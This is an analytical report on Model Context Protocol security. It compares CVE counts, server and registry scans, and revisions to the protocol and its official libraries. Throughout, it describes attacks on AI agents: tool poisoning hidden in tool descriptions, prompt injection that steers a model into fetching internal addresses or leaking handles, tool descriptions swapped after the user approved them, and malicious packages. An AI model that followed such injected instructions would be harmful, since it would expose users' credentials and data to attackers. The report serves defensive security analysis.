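In March 2026, *MCP Security 2026* claimed "30 CVEs in 60 days", meaning January and February. It also gives percentages by type, such as 43% for shell injection and 20% for flaws in clients and other tooling. These percentages fit a list of about 30 flaws, so such a list may exist. But the article doesn't include one, and the CVE numbers it gives are all from 2025. Ten days later, CloudTweaks' *MCP Security* (2026) made the same claim in almost the same words, so it adds no evidence.

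The claimed total of 30 is quite possible, but nobody can check it without a list. Dumbris lists nine CVEs for the first three months of 2026, and He and colleagues found seven flaws from 2026. Only the MCPJam Inspector flaw is in both lists, so together they contain 15 different flaws. Each list lacks most of the flaws in the other, partly because Dumbris's list covers an extra month.

Dumbris wrongly claims that MCP had no CVEs in 2024 and 2025 combined, and uses this to argue that the rate is accelerating. The Inspector, mcp-remote and git server flaws all became public in 2025. Arve Kjoelen, a former head of security at McAfee, counted 99 MCP-related CVEs for that year, according to the MCP monitoring company's post. About 60% of those were command injection, compared with Shi and colleagues' 51%.

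Later headline figures are also hard to reconcile. *MCP Security Vulnerabilities in 2026* (Pico, 2026) counts more than 40 CVEs from January to April 2026 alone, while Forkast gives "over 40" as the total for all MCP software by early August. Both can be true, since "over 40" has no upper limit, but Forkast's figure is then a poor guide to the total. Patch Day Alert's *50 CVEs in 18 months is not a growing pain* takes its number from a catalogue of more than 50 "known vulnerabilities", which may not all have CVE numbers. Another catalogue, from mcp-security-workshop (2026), includes published demonstrations as well as CVEs, so its number of entries isn't a CVE count either.

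| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Up to February 2026 | Selected CVEs in servers, clients and libraries | 24 |
| Shi and colleagues | Up to February 2026 | CVEs and issue reports for open-source servers | 53 |
| Kjoelen | 2025 | MCP-related CVEs | 99 |
| *MCP Security 2026* | January and February 2026 | CVEs in servers, clients and infrastructure | Over 30 |
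| Dumbris | January to March 2026 | CVEs in MCP products | 9 |
| Pico | January to April 2026 | CVEs in MCP implementations | More than 40 |
| Forkast | Up to early August 2026 | Disclosed CVEs in MCP implementations | Over 40 |
| Patch Day Alert | About 18 months | Known vulnerabilities, with or without a CVE | Over 50 |

The list by He and colleagues has many faults, but readers can find them because the team published all 24 CVE numbers and showed how it classified each one. A useful count needs at least a list like this, a rule for what belongs on it and a cutoff date.

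The team also maintains its dataset and invites corrections. It relies on periodic manual searches to find new flaws. The paper came out in November 2026, but its latest total is the 24 from February. That total predates the nginx-ui flaw and the one in LiteLLM's test endpoints, which became public in March and April.

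## What scans of servers and registries show

Vulnerability databases list only reported flaws, such as those that He and colleagues and Shi and colleagues counted. In a scan, researchers collect as many MCP servers as they can and check them all in the same way, including those with no reported flaws. This lets them estimate how common a weakness is, but they rely mostly on automated checks, which are often wrong.

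### A test of servers on the public internet

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes a test of internet-facing servers in July 2026. A program collected web addresses from eleven sources, including registries and search engines for internet-connected machines. It sent each address the greeting that opens an MCP connection and counted only those that answered correctly. Four runs confirmed 640 different servers. A second program tested 414 of them, for example by sending tools text that a vulnerable server would run as a command or database query.

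Padilla checked the strongest results by hand and reported 68 flaws to maintainers. Nineteen were public by the time of the paper. One of these was an SQL injection flaw in a document search server. A search containing SQL produced a much longer reply than normal. The maintainer has since fixed the flaw.

The evidence for a second public flaw, in a document-processing server called epwforge, is weaker than it looks. The server had a tool that fetched any URL. A request for the internal address where Amazon's cloud provides credentials to its machines took 11.9 seconds, while a comparison request took 0.3 seconds. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the credentials, but that internal service normally answers almost immediately, so the connection may have timed out. The delay does suggest that the server accepted the address, which was reason enough to fix the flaw.

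The count of 68 flaws does not show what share of servers are vulnerable, because one server can have several flaws. The automated tests flagged many more problems, including possible command injection in 38 servers, but Padilla has not yet measured how often these tests raise false alarms.

### When a missing login matters

Of the 414 tested servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token, so Padilla is wrong to later call this the "91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers". In the third run, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential.

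The 91.8% is probably too high even as a figure for OAuth, because the test left out servers that rejected its first messages, as a well-protected server would do with an unknown client. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate from 7,973 live servers. About 41% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30% used OAuth.

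A server can be open to everyone without being flawed. A weather server gives everybody the same public forecast, so a login would protect little besides the operator's computing bill. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who could connect to it could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

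The danger of an open server depends on what its tools can reach. Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run commands without a login, which would be far more serious than an open weather server. One server can offer several such tools. The count relies on tool names, such as `run_command`, and descriptions, and it may include honeypots.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth for login and found at least one login flaw in every one. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new application register itself with the login system. The team could not test another 316 servers because of strict company access controls, so the sample probably lacks some of the best-protected ones.

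### Servers that disappear between scans

Of the 464 servers that answered in Padilla's third run, 193 (41.6%) did not answer three days later. Many were probably temporary, such as previews of unfinished software or programs on a developer's laptop.

Any total count of servers is hard to interpret. The figure of 640 combines servers seen on different days, and no single run found more than 464. But a single scan misses most servers that run for only a few hours. Timing also affects percentages. In the third run, 41 of 464 servers (8.8%) had a critical rating, compared with 35 of 296 (11.8%) in the fourth. The number of critical servers fell, but their share rose because the other servers disappeared faster.

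A server's disappearance doesn't show that anyone fixed it, since the same code may return at another address. The fourth run found only 25 servers that were not in the third, so if the results were accurate, the number of servers fell by more than a third in three days. It seems more likely that some had not shut down but were asleep, overloaded or blocking the scanner. A repeat scan an hour later would have helped to tell these cases apart.

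### Correcting the registry census for false alarms

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined source code instead of contacting live servers. The official MCP registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of them. Most of the others had no working link to a public GitHub repository. A scanner searched the code for 31 text patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness and found a high-severity match in 11.1% of the servers.

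Such a search can't easily distinguish a function that runs a fixed command from one that runs a stranger's text. Kraishan therefore checked 42 matches of each kind by hand, except for tool poisoning, which had no matches. The share that proved real is the scanner's precision for that kind. Multiplying the number of flagged servers by the precision gives a corrected estimate. For command injection, it works like this:

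1. The scanner flagged 152 of the 14,353 servers, or 1.06%.
2. Of the 42 matches checked by hand, 7 were real, so the precision was 7/42, or about 17%.
3. 152 × 7/42 is about 25 servers, or 0.18% of those scanned.

With only 42 matches checked, the result is uncertain, and Kraishan gives a range of 0.09% to 0.32%, or roughly 13 to 46 servers.

The correction made less difference to network exposure, such as when a server has its login switched off or accepts requests from any website. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers for this, and 30 of the 42 matches checked were real, which leaves about 981 servers, or 6.8%. After correction, about 7.6% of servers have at least one high-severity weakness, so network exposure accounts for most of that share.

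The correction removes false alarms but does not add the problems the scanner missed. Kraishan checked 120 files without a match and found real problems in two. He describes this miss rate as small, but across the 248,817 files scanned it would mean about 4,000 files with missed problems, nearly as many as the scanner's 4,719 matches. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true share of servers with a serious weakness could be well above 7.6%.

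Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning (instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description), while Padilla's live test flagged 47 of 414 servers for it. The two studies covered different servers. Neither result is conclusive, because Kraishan's patterns would miss disguised instructions and some of Padilla's flags may be false alarms.

### What changes after publication

In the registry, 8,900 servers had published more than one version. Kraishan found that 51.1% of these had changed their description, packages or web addresses, and 40.6% had done so "silently", keeping the same identifiers while the content or destination changed. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because any rewritten description counts as a silent change, even a corrected typo.

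More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) kept the same name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but the registry can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A client that has saved the old address may also keep using it. If the old domain expires, somebody else could register it and receive the client's requests. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security found expired domains among 15,465 listed servers and found no vetting by the marketplaces.

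The registry does not store tool definitions, so it would have no record if a server changed a tool's description after the user had approved it, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity match. Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both, which seems plausible, though the data can't confirm it. Popularity was a poor guide to safety. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* reaches the same conclusion from 9,695 servers. Those with a verification badge had nearly as many security issues on average as those without.

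### The same request forgery flaw in five organisations

The census's corrected estimate was that just under 1% of servers fetch web addresses without checking them. This mistake can lead to server-side request forgery, the flaw found earlier in Markdownify. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found this flaw in servers from five organizations, all of which have fixed it: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

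As with Markdownify, an injected instruction can make the model give an internal address to a tool that fetches documents. The internal machine trusts the server and replies, and the server passes the reply to the model. The attacker then needs a way to get the reply out of the agent, unless the attacker can send requests to the server directly. On a cloud machine, the reply may contain credentials. According to Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, a single mishandled URL can give an attacker a foothold in a cloud account.

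Checking the domain name does not stop a server from reaching internal addresses, because a harmless-looking domain can point to one and a permitted website can redirect the server to one. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check the IP address and had no strict limit on redirects. This flaw, CVE-2026-14540, affects versions 0.3.0 through 1.4.0 and has a severity score of 8.0. Google has since added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a defence against DNS rebinding.

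JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation. One accepted only approved domains, while the other fetched any URL, according to Mohiuddin. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched URLs supplied by the caller, so the flaw did not come from the original code.

Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would make this mistake, and sees the five cases as proof that the problem is structural. The cases show that well-funded security teams can miss it. Estimating how common it is would also require the number of servers that Mohiuddin checked and found safe. Google confirmed its own case in an advisory, but Stanciuc's account of the others relies largely on Mohiuddin. The five organisations made the same kind of mistake in different code, so each had to write its own fix.

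### The claim of 47 malicious servers

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, states that researchers identified 47 malicious MCP servers on public registries. Chu cites a study by Liu and colleagues, but it does not support the claim. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious agent skills and say their data does not cover MCP servers.

The 47 servers that Padilla flagged for tool poisoning can't be the source either, because that test took place in July 2026, after Chu's search for papers ended in April. Attackers have published malicious MCP servers, including the fake Postmark package, but 47 is not a usable count of them.

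### Pattern matches, live tests and confirmed reports

Pattern-matching scans cover the most servers but provide the weakest evidence. The browser company Island scanned 33,563 server builds, of which 49% had at least one security finding and 36% matched a rule marked for priority review (Mitchell, 2026, *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*). Island did not class these matches as confirmed vulnerabilities.

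Running the software gives stronger evidence. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, describes a program called ToFu that gives a server's tools hostile input and checks whether they break the limits stated in their descriptions. A tool described as reading only one folder fails if it opens a file outside that folder. The researchers verified 253 flaws in 118 of 273 open-source servers, or 43%. This method could catch mistakes that a search for missing checks might not, such as the one in the official filesystem server, which checked links but ignored the result.

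| Study | What the researchers checked | Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island, reported by Mitchell | 33,563 server builds | 36% matched a priority rule | Unconfirmed pattern matches |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 listed servers | About 7.6% had a high-severity weakness | Pattern matches, corrected by a hand-checked sample |
| ToFu, reported by Divya | Tools of 273 open-source servers | 43% had a flaw | Tests that ran the tools |
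| Padilla | 414 live servers | 68 flaws | Live tests, checked by hand |
| Shi and colleagues | Public records and issue reports | 53 flaws | Reports, 41 of them followed by a fix |

ToFu's tests show that a tool's code is unsafe, but not that an attacker can reach a copy of it. A live test shows what an outsider could do to a particular server that day. Researchers have to limit these tests because the servers belong to other people, and may therefore miss flaws that a real attacker would find. A confirmed report is more useful than either for deciding whether to update, since it usually names the vulnerable versions. However, a tool may have no report only because nobody has checked it for flaws.

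Command injection accounts for about half of the reported flaws that Shi and colleagues counted, but by Kraishan's corrected estimate it affects only 0.18% of all scanned servers. Both figures can be right because one is a share of flaws and the other a share of servers. Researchers also have more reason to report a flaw that lets an attacker run commands than a missing login on a demonstration server.

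## How the protocol and its official libraries changed

Dhamsania (2026) notes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that the version of MCP Anthropic released in November 2024 had no rules for logging in, so each server developer had to invent some. The protocol's maintainers have since published four revisions, in March, June and November 2025 and on 28 July 2026. They have also repaired the official libraries, and these repairs sometimes improved security more than the revisions did.

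### A standard login in March 2025

The Model Context Protocol's March 2025 changelog lists a login framework based on OAuth 2.1. It lets operators restrict access to private servers without designing their own login. The specification still recommends a login but doesn't require one, so the framework doesn't protect servers whose operators leave it out.

The same revision replaced the HTTP transport, which used two addresses, with one that needs a single address. A year later, attackers exploited nginx-ui, which still used two addresses and checked for a login on only one of them. With the new transport, the developers would have had only one address to protect, though they could still have left out the check.

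### Why a token should work on only one server

In June 2025 the maintainers separated MCP servers from the login servers that issue tokens. An MCP server now specifies which login server the client should use. Parecki (2025), a contributor to the change, wrote that the aim was to fit better with existing OAuth systems.

Suppose Ana's company uses one login server for all its tools, including an MCP server for payroll. An attacker persuades Ana to connect a note-taking server as well:

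1. The client asks the note-taking server where to log in, and the server gives the address of the company's real login server.
2. Ana recognises the page and logs in. The login server gives the client a token.
3. The client sends the token to the note-taking server with its next request.
4. The attacker, who runs that server, sends the token to the payroll server. The token is genuine, so the payroll server lets the attacker in as Ana.

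The June changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) requires clients to use resource indicators to prevent this kind of theft. The client must name the MCP server when it requests a token. The login server records that name in the token, and the payroll server rejects any token issued for another server. The protection requires all three steps. If the payroll server doesn't check the name, the attack still works.

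A thief can still use a stolen token on the server it was issued for. The attackers who took Drift's Salesforce tokens used them on Salesforce, so resource indicators would not have stopped them. The current Model Context Protocol roadmap includes work on DPoP, which ties each token to a private key held by the client. A stolen token would then be useless without the key, although an attacker deep inside an operator's systems might get both.

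### Consent for local servers in November 2025

Since November 2025, clients have had to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). WorkOS adds that clients may not install one in the background. In the Slack attack, Cursor started a new server before the developer could refuse, which the consent rule now forbids.

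Consent would not have protected the people who installed the fake MIOU servers, because they wanted those servers. It also does little to protect a hosted settings page, where the stranger who enters the command also gives the consent. The official library still runs any command it receives, as Anthropic intends.

The revision also let a client start with few permissions and request more when a task needs them. This limits what an injected instruction can reach, provided the server offers narrow permissions.

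The maintainers also recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves. A client publishes a description of itself at a fixed web address instead of registering with every login server. The older method, dynamic client registration, was involved in the most common kind of login flaw that Zhou and colleagues found. The July 2026 revision deprecated it, but login servers that don't support the new method can still use it.

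### The end of sessions in July 2026

Previously, a client opened a connection with a handshake and could receive a session ID, which it attached to every later request. Someone who stole the ID might have been able to act as the client's user. The July 2026 revision removed both the handshake and the session ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now includes all the client information the server needs, so any of an operator's machines can answer it.

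The revision also addresses mix-up attacks, which exploit a client that deals with several login servers:

1. The client starts a login with a malicious login server.
2. That server redirects the user to an honest login server, where the user logs in.
3. The honest server returns a one-time code to the client.
4. The client believes the code came from the malicious server and sends it there. The attacker can exchange it for a token.

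Login servers should now put their own name in the reply that contains the code, and the client must compare that name with the name of the server it started with. In this attack the names differ, so the client stops at step 3. But if the honest server leaves its name out, the client has nothing to compare and carries on. The maintainers plan to make clients reject replies without a name in a later version, according to the release candidate post from Model Context Protocol (2026).

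Servers may now ask the user a question only while handling a request from the client. A compromised server can therefore no longer ask for a password at other times, but it can still ask during a tool call.

### A protection that the libraries left off

The specification requires HTTP servers to check the Origin header as a defence against DNS rebinding. This attack lets a malicious web page call the tools of an HTTP server that runs on the user's machine and requires no login. The official TypeScript library contained a protection against it but left it switched off, a flaw published as CVE-2025-66414 on 2 December 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 7.6 and lists affected versions back to 0.1.0. STDIO servers are not affected.

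Version 1.24.0 turned the protection on, but only for servers that developers create with the helper function `createMcpExpressApp()` and run on localhost. Developers with a custom web setup have to add the check themselves, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025). He et al. overlook this when they write that the fix spread widely as projects updated. A developer with a custom setup could install 1.24.0, get a clean result from a vulnerability scanner and still be exposed.

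Three other official libraries had much the same flaw:

| Library | CVE number | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414 | 1.24.0, for servers made with the helper |
| Python | CVE-2025-66416 | 1.23.0 |
| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | 1.4.0 |
| Java | CVE-2026-35568 | 1.0.0 |

He and colleagues attribute the TypeScript flaw to a gap in the specification. That explanation does not apply to the official Java library, which did not check the Origin header at all, "in violation of the MCP specification", according to the advisory reproduced in Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability*.

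The best argument for safe defaults is that they protect even the users of developers who have never heard of DNS rebinding, as soon as those developers update. A written rule protects users only if each developer reads it, understands the attack and writes the check correctly. The TypeScript and Python libraries have each passed a billion downloads, according to the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026). That is a count of downloads rather than developers, but few of the developers who use the libraries can have studied the transport rules.

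The Go and TypeScript libraries differ in when they protect local servers by default. pcarleton (2026) proposed the Go fix in *feat: add automatic DNS rebinding protection for localhost servers* to make it hard to run an unprotected local server by mistake. The Go library checks every request that arrives through a local address, even if the server listens on all network interfaces, unless developers deliberately switch the check off. When a server listens on all interfaces, the TypeScript library drops its default protection and expects the developer to list the permitted host names, according to Model Context Protocol's *Serve with Express*. The Go check can reject legitimate requests that come through a proxy on the same machine, so some developers will switch it off.

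The Go change also had to pass a test in the protocol's conformance suite, a set of automated checks that the maintainers use to rate the official libraries. Since the July 2026 revision, a proposed change to the standard cannot become final until the suite has a matching test. This should make it harder for a library to go years without following a rule.

### The parser flaw

CVE-2026-0621, published in January 2026, let an attacker freeze a server built with the TypeScript library. MCP servers can offer documents and other data at addresses that follow a template, and the library turns each template into a search pattern. If a template accepted a comma-separated list of values, the pattern could match each comma either as a separator or as part of a value.

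An address with one comma therefore has two possible readings, one with two commas has four, and one with 30 has 2³⁰, or about a billion. If the address does not fit the template, the program may try every reading before it gives up. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026), this fully occupies the processor, and the server stops answering any client. The attack, called regular expression denial of service, affects only servers that use such templates and accept requests from untrusted clients. It does not expose data.

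Developers who used these templates had not written the faulty pattern and would have had no reason to look for it, so only a new version of the library could protect them. Docker's *CVE-2026-0621* gives the fixed version as 1.25.2. He et al. recommend 1.25.1, but NVD's *CVE-2026-0621 Detail* lists that version as vulnerable.

### Which changes responded to an attack

It is tempting to read this history as a series of responses to the flaws that researchers published. The maintainers' stated reasons support that reading for only some of the changes:

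| Change | Stated reason | Link to a known flaw or incident |
|---|---|---|
| Login framework, March 2025 | None in the changelog | None shown |
| Tokens for one server, June 2025 | Malicious servers could obtain tokens | Describes an attack, cites no incident |
| Consent for local servers, November 2025 | Local servers can affect the user's machine | Followed the Cursor flaws |
| DNS rebinding default in TypeScript, December 2025 | The library's own advisory | Direct |
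| Parser fix, January 2026 | The library's own advisory | Direct |
| DNS rebinding default in Go, February 2026 | The official security guidance | Followed the TypeScript advisory |
| Name check against mix-ups, July 2026 | One client deals with many servers | Describes an attack, cites no incident |
| Removal of sessions, July 2026 | Scaling | None |
| New request headers, July 2026 | Easier routing | None |

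Changes to the libraries are the easiest to link to published flaws, because fixes there respond to particular reports. Even so, some links are unclear. Anthropic added a session token to MCP Inspector in June 2025 to guard against malicious web pages, and the TypeScript library got its default protection almost six months later. Both changes address DNS rebinding, but the library's advisory does not mention Inspector, so the order of events alone does not show whether the earlier flaw prompted the later fix.

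The largest change, removing sessions, had the least to do with security. Google, which says it led the effort, wanted MCP to handle millions of simultaneous requests on its cloud. With sessions, an operator had to send each client back to the same machine or share the session data between machines. Descope, which sells login software, also says the reason was operational. Removing sessions had the side effect of making stolen session IDs useless.

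### Who has to do the work after the 2026 revision

The network security company Akamai published the fullest criticism of the revision in June 2026, a month before the final version. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri argue that the revision leaves developers to build protections that the protocol used to provide. Akamai sells products that protect web services, so it benefits if companies worry about this, but several of its points are sound.

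Servers that have to remember something between requests now return an identifier, called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. A shopping server, for example, creates a basket and returns a `basket_id`. If handles are easy to guess, an attacker could try other people's. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, adds that an injected instruction could make the model reveal a handle, because handles are ordinary text in the conversation.

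The maintainers consider this visibility an advantage because the model can pass a handle from one tool to another, but that does not answer Kale's argument. A stolen handle, however, is dangerous only if the server treats it as proof of identity. If the server checks on every request that the logged-in user owns the basket, nobody else can use the handle. Developers already needed such checks when MCP had sessions, as Asana's exposure of customer data showed.

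A server can also give the client a block of data to return later, so that it doesn't have to store the data itself. In an example from the release candidate post, a server asks the user to confirm the deletion of three files. The block looks scrambled, but anyone can decode it:

```json
{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}
```

A dishonest client could replace the file names after the user has confirmed. The example has no signature that would reveal the change, and developers tend to copy examples. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that the specification warns developers to verify this data but does not prescribe how. A standard method in the official libraries would be safer than having each developer write their own.

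Two new headers name the operation and the tool in each request. A gateway, a checkpoint in front of an operator's servers, can read them without opening the message. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a gateway that allows each customer ten database queries a minute. An attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the message, but the specification requires servers to reject such a request, so the attack fails on any server that follows the rule. The headers do not identify the caller or show whether the call is allowed, as Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* notes, so a gateway still has to check the login.

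Developers can also have the client copy a tool's argument into a header. This creates a new way to leak a secret, because if a developer chooses an argument that contains an API key, the key may end up in the logs of every machine the request passes through.

Other parts of the criticism are weaker. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that a client could add a note to a request falsely claiming that it is an administrator, but clients could always put false claims in a tool's arguments. They also credit the 2026 revision with introducing OAuth 2.1, which the protocol adopted in March 2025.

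The maintainers have published no direct reply to Akamai. SecurityWeek, reporting the criticism, says the protocol is not becoming more vulnerable, but the servers built on it can go wrong in more ways. That seems fair. The official libraries have already had one such error. In versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the TypeScript library, one client could receive another's response if the developer used the same server object for both. According to GCVE's *Mcp Typescript Sdk*, this is most common in servers that already worked without sessions. Version 1.26.0 fixed the error, and the library's current documentation has developers create a new server object for every request.

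Hyrax (2026) warns that a developer who removes sessions when moving to the new version, but doesn't add a login check to each request, leaves the server open. A server built like nginx-ui, which relied on a session ID at its second address, would have no protection for its tool calls once sessions were removed.

### What the revisions leave out

None of the four revisions would have stopped a malicious package. A user's machine runs the package before the client and server exchange their first message, and `postmark-mcp` could follow every rule of the protocol while it copied emails to its publisher.

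Prompt injection also remains possible, because the protocol delivers text to the model but can't control how the model interprets it. Since March 2025, servers have been able to label a tool as read-only or destructive, which helps a client decide when to ask the user for approval. But each server writes its own labels, so a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only.

The July 2026 revision makes it easier for a non-malicious server to request confirmation during a call. In the release post, Supabase's head of product welcomed this as a way to confirm queries that would delete data. But the demonstrated attack on Supabase's server deleted nothing, so the server would also have to request confirmation for queries that add data, and users approve most confirmation requests.

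The revision also gives clients a new way to subscribe to notices that a server's list of tools has changed. But clients depend on the server to send these notices, and the changelog does not require them to ask the user for approval again after a change. A server could therefore still replace a harmless tool description with a malicious one, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

### How far older servers lag

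The official TypeScript, Python, Go and C# libraries supported the new revision on the day it came out. Existing servers change only when their developers update them, and nobody has published a count of how many follow each revision.

Estimates of how many MCP servers use OAuth for login are rough. Hyrax cites a survey by the security company Astrix that found 8.5%, while Zhou and colleagues found 30% among live remote servers. The two studies may have covered different kinds of server, so the difference is not evidence of progress. The specification still lets a server go without a login, so many servers without OAuth break no rule, although Hyrax claims that OAuth has been mandatory for HTTP servers since November 2025. In their roadmap, the maintainers acknowledge that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens.

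Under a policy adopted with the July revision, the maintainers must wait at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature. This gives developers time to adapt but keeps the older registration method available until at least July 2027. The Model Context Protocol project's blog lists 30 March and 28 September 2027 as the target dates for the next two revisions.
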